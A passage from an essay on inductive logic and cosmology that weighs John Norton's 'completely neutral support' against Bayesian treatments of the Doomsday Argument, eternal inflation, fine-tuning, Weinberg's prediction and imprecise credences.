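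The footnote helps less with the brains from black holes. A brain with a false memory of reading an instrument has not run an experiment, so anyone who starts from "our own run" has already assumed that we are not such brains. Bostrom can say these brains are too rare to worry about, but Norton needs another reason for assuming we are not among them.

Another of Bostrom's examples separates the two views more sharply. God tosses a fair coin and creates three people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, two have black beards and one has a white beard, with the numbers reversed for tails. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. SSA gives this observation a likelihood of 2/3 on heads and 1/3 on tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Norton could agree if a second random process had decided which person got which beard. Without one, these likelihoods are unwarranted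 under his condition, so he cannot reach 2/3 even though the coin has real chances.

Bostrom could also appeal to bets. If all 1,000 people bet that they belong to the large civilization, 999 of them win. Bostrom makes the same point about people who bet that they live in a simulation. This is awkward for Norton because of how he justifies probabilities elsewhere. He says that we should match support to physical chances because our support will then agree with the frequency of success. He also allows facts other than chances to justify probabilities, such as those about a racetrack where a bookmaker exploits inconsistent odds. In Bostrom's bet, the set-up guarantees a frequency of success of 999 in 1,000.

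Norton could reply that the frequency describes a policy that everyone follows, and that we need typicality to apply it to one person. The frequency also depends on how people bet, since only one bet in two wins if each civilization places a single joint bet. But for anyone choosing a rule for all 1,000 people to follow in individual bets, the 999 wins seem to be the kind of fact Norton asks for. He does not explain how that fact could justify the rule without affecting how confident each person should be.

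Two more of Bostrom's arguments support the same conclusion. In the first, x% of people have a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects, and Bostrom says that a person who has never been tested should be x% confident of having it. Norton can answer that inheritance shuffles genes, whereas nothing shuffles people into and out of simulations. The second argument is harder for him to answer. It considers a series of cases in which 98%, 99% and then 99.9999% of people live in simulations. If the figure were 100%, we could deduce that we live in one too. Bostrom's confidence rises smoothly toward certainty as the percentage approaches 100, but completely neutral support stays at I as long as even one person lives outside a simulation, and then jumps to 1.

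### Infinitely many universes

The problem of how to count is most severe in eternal inflation, a theory in which very rapid expansion always continues somewhere and produces infinitely many "pocket universes". Cosmologists would like to show that a universe like ours is probable among them, but they cannot compare the number of pockets that resemble ours with the number that don't, because both are infinite. Finding a suitable way to assign probabilities is known as the measure problem.

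Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, explains the difficulty with an example from the physicist Alan Guth. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., half of the whole numbers are odd. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., every number still appears exactly once, but the fraction that are odd approaches two-thirds as the list continues. The fraction depends on the order, and nobody has found an order for the pocket universes that is clearly right. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, proves for a simple model that no measure satisfies certain general axioms he thinks any measure should obey. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017), by contrast, defends cosmologists' practice with a Bayesian framework that allows for infinite populations.

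Guth and most other specialists expect to solve the problem, while the physicist Paul Steinhardt and his colleagues conclude that the theory cannot make testable predictions. Norton thinks that both sides wrongly assume that if there are no probabilities, no inductive reasoning is possible. He numbers the pocket universes and requires that our indifference about which is ours survive any renumbering. Two sets of universes then have the same chance whenever a renumbering turns one into the other. ("Chance" here means whatever quantity the facts support, which need not be a probability.) There are three kinds of sets, apart from the empty set and the set of all universes:

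- finite sets, which he calls "unlikely";
- infinite sets that leave out infinitely many universes, which are "as likely as not";
- infinite sets that leave out only finitely many universes, which are "likely".

Suppose the density of matter and energy is within 10% of a certain value in infinitely many pocket universes, within 20% of it in a larger infinite set, and further away in infinitely many others. A density within 10% then has the same chance as one within 20%. Sampling wouldn't reveal a hidden probability. If we picked one universe from each of 1,000 infinite groups, every number of successes from 0 to 1,000 would have the same chance. Norton therefore agrees with the critics that eternal inflation predicts very little of use, but he reaches this conclusion using a logic that fits the theory.

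This logic differs from completely neutral support in a way that matters for the supposed fallacy. Under complete neutrality, a disjunction of many possibilities has no more support than any one of them, but here a single universe is "unlikely" and the disjunction of all the others is "likely". If we could number van Inwagen's possible worlds, the same logic would make it likely that something exists. If this logic works for infinitely many universes, it is hard to see why a group of 999 people should not have a greater chance than a group of one.

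With some hesitation, Norton adds a ranking of larger sets above smaller ones, which he thinks background facts should ultimately justify. He could also point out that eternal inflation provides definite units to count, whereas we might count people, minutes or civilizations when we ask who we are. That defense is reasonable, but it narrows the charge of fallacy, because the number of possibilities joined by "or" would then be irrelevant only when nothing settles how to count them.

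### Fine-tuning

Physicists have calculated that small changes to some constants of nature would have made life impossible. For example, atoms and molecules exist only if the masses of electrons and two kinds of quark lie in a narrow range. Many people conclude that a universe with life is very improbable and needs an explanation, perhaps a multiverse or a designer.

Norton rejects the first step, which treats the values of the constants as improbable and so in need of explanation. Our theories give no grounds for the constants to have the values they do, so the evidence about those values is neutral. Physicists often express this by giving each value a low prior probability. But in ordinary physics, a low probability means that we don't expect an event and that we look for an explanation if it happens. Calling a neutral case improbable therefore adds an unjustified demand for explanation.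 Norton doesn't object to explaining the constants, but he says the demand for an explanation needs another basis. He adds that we can't demand an explanation of everything, since whatever explained the constants would itself need explaining. He suspects that we often decide a fact needed explaining only after a new theory has explained it.

Barnes (2017) gives the opposing case in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*. Suppose a theory has a free parameter, a constant whose value the theory does not fix, and this parameter can lie anywhere from 0 to R. If nothing favors one value over another, Barnes spreads probability evenly over the range. If the data fit only a stretch of width d, their likelihood is d/R. A theory is fine-tuned if this fraction is very small. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) describes the fraction as a penalty on theories that need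 a narrow range of values to account for the data.

Norton disputes spreading probability evenly over a constant's possible values, but an example from Barnes shows how doing so can help compare theories. One theory lets a constant lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while a rival derives a value of exactly 0.5 from a symmetry. A rough measurement gives 0.45 ± 0.2. This covers a range of width 0.4, so the likelihood is 0.4 on the first theory and 1 on the second. A better measurement gives 0.50002 ± 0.00005, and the likelihood on the first theory falls to 0.0001. The data now favor the symmetry by 10,000 to 1, up from 2.5 to 1.

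The second measurement would surely impress physicists more. If support is completely neutral, both results have the value I given the first theory, so the added precision makes no difference. Norton's rule for updating doesn't help, because it applies only when both theories entail the evidence. He may be right that using a flat prior assumes too much about the constant, but his replacement cannot explain why a precise match should impress us more than a rough one.

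Barnes must also explain where R comes from, since no probability can be spread evenly over an infinite range. For constants with physical units, he takes the limits from the Planck scale, a set of natural units built from fundamental constants. For pure numbers, he says that the distribution need not be flat. He also says that a theory without a justified prior for its constants is not testable, because it gives no definite likelihood for the data. Much of physics requires less than this. As Barnes notes, we can often estimate a constant from data if the prior is roughly flat near the measured value, whatever it does elsewhere. Fine-tuning arguments need a prior over the whole range, for which we have the least evidence.

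### Weinberg's prediction

The physicist Steven Weinberg made what may be the best-known successful prediction from typicality, about the vacuum energy density, which is the energy per unit volume of empty space. Estimates from particle-physics models are about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the observed value. Galaxies cannot form if the density is too high, and in 1987 Weinberg used this to set an upper limit on it, about a decade before astronomers found evidence that it is not zero.

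He and his collaborators then went beyond the limit. As Benétreau-Dupin explains, they gave each value a probability proportional to

(prior probability of the value) × (average number of galaxies that form at that value).

The predictions use the number of galaxies as a proxy for the number of observers and assume a flat prior over the range in which galaxies can form. They are within a few orders of magnitude of the observed value, and one later calculation puts the median at about 20 times that value. Page (2007), in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, measures typicality by the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. Half the probability lies below the median. If fewer galaxies form at higher densities, at least a twentieth of that half lies in the lowest twentieth of the range below the median. A value as low as ours therefore has a probability of at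 least 2.5%, which makes it somewhat unusual but not absurdly so.

Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, distinguishes the choice of measure, the choice of which regions to exclude because they lack the right conditions, and the assumption that we are typical of what remains. Excluding regions without galaxies accounts for most of Weinberg's improvement on the particle physics estimate, and Norton has no reason to object to it. The other two assumptions add the prediction that the density should not be very far below the limit. If support were completely neutral over the remaining range, we would have no more reason to expect a density just below the limit than one a trillion times smaller. The observed value is fairly close to the limit, so in this case probabilistic reasoning predicted something that neutral support does not.

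Weinberg's reason for the flat prior was that the range that allows galaxies is tiny compared with the values that particle physics suggests, so a prior that varies smoothly on the larger scale will be almost flat within it. A prior like Gott's, which is flat over the logarithm of the density, is not smooth in this sense, because it rises steeply as the density approaches zero and would favor densities far below the limit. Benétreau-Dupin objects that a flat prior does not express ignorance, since it makes the density three times as likely to lie in a given third of the range as in a given ninth.

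Norton doesn't have to dismiss the prediction. He cites Weinberg's work as one of the attempts to base probabilities on the physics of a multiverse, and he considers this the right approach, although the facts may not be enough to support the probabilities. If universes arise by a chance process whose law makes the distribution nearly flat, the prior is justified in the same way as in Norton's second imaginary multiverse. We would still need a reason to treat ourselves as a random draw from the galaxies.

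The success of Weinberg's prediction might itself be a reason to assume typicality, since Norton holds that whether probability applies to a system is an empirical question. But it is only one result, and Olum's failed prediction that we live in a large civilization counts against typicality. Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, shows how a Bayesian could weigh such evidence by testing each cosmological theory together with an assumption about how typical we are. In his simple models, if the theory is fixed, assuming typicality gives the observations a higher likelihood than other assumptions do. If the theory can vary too, a different theory combined with an assumption that we are atypical sometimes gives them a higher likelihood still.

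## Replies that keep probability, and whether a neutral state can learn

Many Bayesians find the Doomsday Argument as hard to believe as Norton does, but they look for the mistake in its assumptions and keep the rules of probability.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) changes the priors. Its defenders multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, on the ground that each of us is more likely to exist if more people do. Take the earlier example, in which the total number of humans is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with equal priors. SIA makes the larger total 1,000 times as probable as the smaller one. Our birth rank then favors the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, so the two are equally probable again. For any two totals N1 and N2 above our rank,

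(1/2 × N1 × 1/N1) / (1/2 × N2 × 1/N2) = 1.

We keep whatever estimate of the danger we had before we thought about our rank.

The drawback is that SIA favors populous universes before any observations are made. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival, our existence alone multiplies its odds against that rival by a trillion. Benétreau-Dupin quotes the philosopher Dennis Dieks's complaint that armchair reasoning would then decide between cosmological models, and that we would be certain in advance that the universe is infinite. Norton has little reason to want this reply, since he never introduces the factor 1/N that SIA's factor of N is meant to cancel. SIA also treats our existence like the outcome of a draw, and no physical process made that draw either.

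The statistician Radford Neal gets the same result without a reference class. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, we condition on everything we know, including all our memories, but leave out words like "I" and "now". The evidence is then that someone exists with exactly these memories. People born millions of years from now could not remember growing up in our time, so adding them does not make the evidence more probable, and the odds between the two totals stay the same. The method has a problem if the universe is infinite, because then every possible set of memories belongs to someone, whichever theory is true. Bostrom used universes of that kind to argue that science needs the self-sampling assumption.

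These replies remove the doomsday shift, but they don't defend flat priors. Eva lists several attempts to justify the principle of indifference as a rule for sharp credences (degrees of belief with a single exact value). Roger White bases the principle on evidential support, arguing that if the evidence for two claims is perfectly balanced, we have no basis for being more confident of one than of the other. He blames the paradoxes on our judgments of balance. In the cube factory, balanced evidence about the lengths and about the areas would imply that the evidence is equally good for an area of 1 to 2 square feet and for one of 1 to 4. White finds that result absurd even without bringing in probability, so he concludes that one of the judgments of balance must be wrong. Norton accepts the result, so the paradoxes alone cannot settle their disagreement.

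Jon Williamson defends indifference as a form of caution. He argues that strong beliefs lead to risky actions, so without evidence we should keep our beliefs near the middle. But a flat distribution over many possibilities makes us nearly certain that any given one is false, and we could act quite boldly on that confidence.

### Sets of probability functions

A person with imprecise credences avoids this near-certainty by not settling on one probability function. Benétreau-Dupin follows the philosopher James Joyce, who compares such a state of belief to a committee. Each member has an ordinary probability function and updates it by Bayes' theorem, and the person's opinions are whatever all the members agree on. For three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, Benétreau-Dupin gives this example:

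| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Member 2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Member 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The committee treats the three possibilities alike. It also doesn't favor any possibility over its negation, or the reverse, because its members disagree. A single flat distribution would make each possibility half as probable as its negation.

This partly meets Norton's criteria for neutral support, but the probabilities are still additive. All three members give "A1 or A2" a higher probability than A1, while Norton wants the two to have equal support. Benétreau-Dupin considers adding members who give one of the possibilities zero probability, but rejects the idea because nobody should rule out something that the background leaves open. He turns instead to a strict decision rule, interval dominance, under which we prefer one claim to another only if the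 first's lowest probability exceeds the second's highest. The lowest probability of "A1 or A2" is 0.1 and the highest probability of A1 is 0.9, so we prefer neither.

He admits that this rule is often too strict to be useful. It also brings back Eva's objection to Norton. "A1 or A2" is true whenever A1 is, and every member of the committee thinks it more probable. Yet someone who follows interval dominance has no reason to pay even a cent to exchange a bet on A1 for the same bet on "A1 or A2". The committee seems more sensible without the rule, even though it then fails Norton's test.

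In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton objects that such sets use an additive calculus to simulate a logic that is not additive, and that they violate invariance under negation. A probability function rises from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for a tautology as claims get weaker, and negation reverses that order. If we gave every claim the probability that Member 3 gives its negation, A1 and A2 would each get 0.95, which no probability function allows because they cannot both be true.

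Benétreau-Dupin grants this and asks for a weaker condition. If one member gives a claim probability p, some member should give it 1 − p, but this need not be the same member for every claim. His three-member committee fails even this test, since no member gives A1 a probability of 0.1 to balance Member 1's 0.9. The set of all probability functions passes, because its members' probabilities for any open claim cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

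Norton's objection about negation therefore matters less than it first appears. He accepts that the value I is equivalent to the statistician Peter Walley's representation of ignorance, which gives every open claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. He still objects that sets of probability functions are superfluous where they reproduce I and will fail elsewhere, for instance when outcomes are so irregular that no such function covers them. But sets can also represent states between neutrality and a sharp probability, which Norton's three values cannot.

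### Gott and Weinberg with imprecise priors

Benétreau-Dupin applies the method to Gott's forecast. He replaces Gott's prior for the total number of people, N, with a family of priors k/N^γ, one for each γ greater than 1, where k makes the probabilities sum to 1. He updates each prior on our rank r, keeping the likelihood 1/N. In the preprint of *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, he says the 95% upper bound on N grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the family as a whole makes no prediction.

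The calculation gives a different result. Each posterior is proportional to 1/N^(γ+1), so the probability that N exceeds x is (r/x)^γ, and the 95% bound is

r × 20^(1/γ).

If r people have lived so far, the 95% upper bound on how many will ever live is about 4.5r for γ = 2 and about 15r for γ = 1.1. For every prior in the family, it is at most 20r, which is Gott's own bound.

A larger set of priors does have the effect he wants. If we add priors that are flat up to some maximum M and zero beyond it, their posteriors are proportional to 1/N between r and M, and the 95% bound is r × (M/r)^0.95. If M is a million times our rank, the bound is about 500,000r, and it grows without limit as M increases. So no single 95% bound holds for every prior in the set. Schwarz's flat prior up to 10^100 is one of these priors, and it made very large totals probable even on its own.

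The original family would also have no common bound if our rank only ruled out totals below it. Without the factor 1/N, the bound becomes r × 20^(1/(γ−1)), which for γ = 1.1 is about ten trillion times our rank. Benétreau-Dupin plays down this factor, pointing out that we still get a prediction if we assume that we live near the beginning or the end of human history instead of at a random point. But those assumptions also relate our rank to the total, and without any such assumption we get no doomsday shift, whether or not we use sets of priors.

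Imprecision is even less effective against the version with two totals. Suppose the committee's priors for a total of 200 billion range from 1% to 99%, which is about as wide as is reasonable. Learning our rank multiplies every member's odds by 1,000, so the probabilities now range from 91% to 99.999%. A very vague opinion has become a confident prediction of doom because all the members share the same likelihood.

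Benétreau-Dupin also replaces the flat prior in Weinberg's prediction of the vacuum energy density with a set of priors over the range in which galaxies can form. For every value in that range, some priors favor it and others do not. If the set is wide enough, the lowest expectation among the posteriors is below the highest among the priors, so under interval dominance no observed density can support the prediction. He justifies this strict rule by the lack of a developed rival to the anthropic explanation. However, a sufficiently wide set would also deny support to almost any other successful prediction. With less demanding rules, he says, the observation still supports Weinberg's reasoning, but less than it does with a flat prior, which is a more believable result.

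### Comparisons and bets

Eva describes a state of belief with comparisons, such as being more confident of one claim than of another, instead of numbers. His rule is that we should leave exclusive possibilities unranked when we have no evidence about them. He also requires that we never be less confident of a claim than of something that entails it, and that if we are at least as confident of p as of q, we are at least as confident of not-q as of not-p.

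Eva proves that when we have no evidence, only one ordering satisfies these requirements. Under that ordering, we are at least as confident of q as of p exactly when p entails q. This seems a better picture of neutrality than Norton's, because it favors no claim over its negation but still makes us more confident of a whole range of possibilities than of only part of it.

The traditional argument for additivity uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton constructs one against someone whose support is completely neutral over A1, A2 and A3. A1 and its negation have equal support, so if any bet on A1 is fair, it must be an even bet that wins or loses 1. The same goes for A2 and A3. Exactly one of the three is true, so a person who takes all three bets wins 1 and loses 2, for a certain net loss of 1.

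Norton replies that this person should refuse the bets. The equal values correctly described the evidence, and the mistake was to turn them into betting odds. He adds that the argument is circular. It requires each bet to have a price at which we would happily take either side. In a long series of similar bets, that price has to match the frequency with which the bets win, and frequencies are additive. Casinos and insurance markets make people quote such prices, and Norton accepts that reasoning there should follow the rules of probability.

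This is a good answer to the Dutch book, but it doesn't answer Eva's gamble, where refusing to trade is the mistake. Some decisions also can't be refused. A government that spends nothing on preventing human extinction has still made a choice, and the value I gives it no guidance.

### Can a neutral state learn?

Norton wanted a neutral starting point partly to keep arbitrary priors from deciding the outcome. They did so for the cosmic parameter, where priors of 0.00095 and 0.00005 became 0.95 and 0.05. Completely neutral support avoids this, but Benétreau-Dupin objects that it is unclear how the neutral value I could ever change. Suppose we repeatedly draw numbered balls from an urn, replacing each one, and want to know whether the draws are biased. We can eventually find the bias if we start with a suitable set of priors, but not with Norton's rules, because a long run of one number is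 logically compatible with nearly every bias.

Norton does allow a neutral state to learn by elimination. In *Why Not Bayes*, he says that neutral support is compatible with a Bayesian style of updating in which evidence refutes some possibilities and support is redistributed over the rest. If evidence rules out A3, then A1 and A2 keep the value I. If it also rules out A2, then A1 gets the value 1. This kind of learning does not help when evidence makes a hypothesis less plausible without refuting it.

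The set of all probability functions has the same defect. Eva takes an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, in which either all or a tenth of the marbles in an urn are green. Each green marble we draw multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. But the set includes priors as close to zero as we like, so after any number of draws some members still give "all green" a probability near 0, and the range stays at 0 to 1. If we keep only the priors between 1% and 99%, three green marbles raise the lowest probability to 91%. But we have to choose the 1%, and with a smaller figure it would take more marbles to reach 91%.

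Eva thinks his comparisons solve the problem. Under his rule for learning, if we already rank "all green, and we draw green" above "a tenth green, and we draw green", then we rank "all green" above "a tenth green" after seeing a green marble. He finds the earlier ranking compelling. But neither of the two combined claims entails the other, so his ordering for total ignorance doesn't include that ranking. Someone who started from that ordering could draw green marbles forever without coming to favor "all green".

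In terms of probability, the ranking that Eva adds gives "all green" a prior above 1/11. He argues that the same assumption would not help someone with imprecise credences, because their range would still run from 0 to 1. This is mistaken, because the assumption narrows the range to between 1/11 and 1, and a single green marble then raises the lower end to 1/2. Under either method, someone can learn if we add this assumption, but not otherwise.

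Norton (2019), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, proves a general result of this kind. He calls a calculus complete if it needs no judgments of support from outside the set of propositions we apply it to. In a complete calculus, degrees of support must depend only on which propositions entail which. Every proposition is built from a list of basic possibilities, which he calls atoms, and each atom has the same logical relations as every other. The support one proposition gives another can therefore depend only on how many atoms each contains and how many they share.

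Norton also requires stability, meaning that degrees of support should eventually settle down as we divide the possibilities more finely. In *No Place to Stand*, Norton (2021) uses an example to show why they don't. The police know that an art thief is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. If they list ten hiding places in each city, the probability that the thief is in Boston is 1/3. If they divide Boston into 1,000 hiding places instead, it rises to 1,000/1,020, or 98%. If they divide New York that finely and leave ten places in Boston, it falls to 1%. Logic alone doesn't determine where they should stop dividing. Also assuming continuity, Norton proves that the only complete and stable calculus is a trivial one, in which all degrees of support approach the same value.

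Without continuity, the limiting values can differ, but only according to the type of logical relation between the propositions. Norton's own values seem to fit this description, since a proposition gets 1 if the background entails it, 0 if the background contradicts it, and I if the background does neither.

In 2010, Norton was still looking for a fuller logic in which neutrality and disfavoring would lie in different directions. He writes in *No Place to Stand* that he had long hoped for a calculus with a neutral starting point, but his attempts failed "again and again". He now thinks they had to fail. This removes one of his reasons for preferring another calculus to probability, because users of any non-trivial calculus, not only Bayesians, cannot find a neutral state from which to learn. The complaint about additivity does not depend on this result, since a probability of 0.001 still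 commits us to 0.999 for the negation.

A subjective Bayesian can avoid the theorem by choosing priors freely, which breaks the symmetry among the atoms. Norton replies that the resulting probabilities mix opinion with evidence. Many subjective Bayesians would agree and say they never expected a calculus to supply everything.

Norton no longer looks for one logic for all subjects. On his material theory of induction, facts about a subject justify the inferences we make about it. Facts about shuffling justify probabilities for cards, and the police can favor New York if they know that the thief has friends there. We learned these facts from earlier investigations, so we never have to start from complete neutrality. This is a plausible account of most science, where we can nearly always draw on knowledge from outside the problem. It helps less with the constants of nature or the total number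 of humans, where we have little such knowledge.
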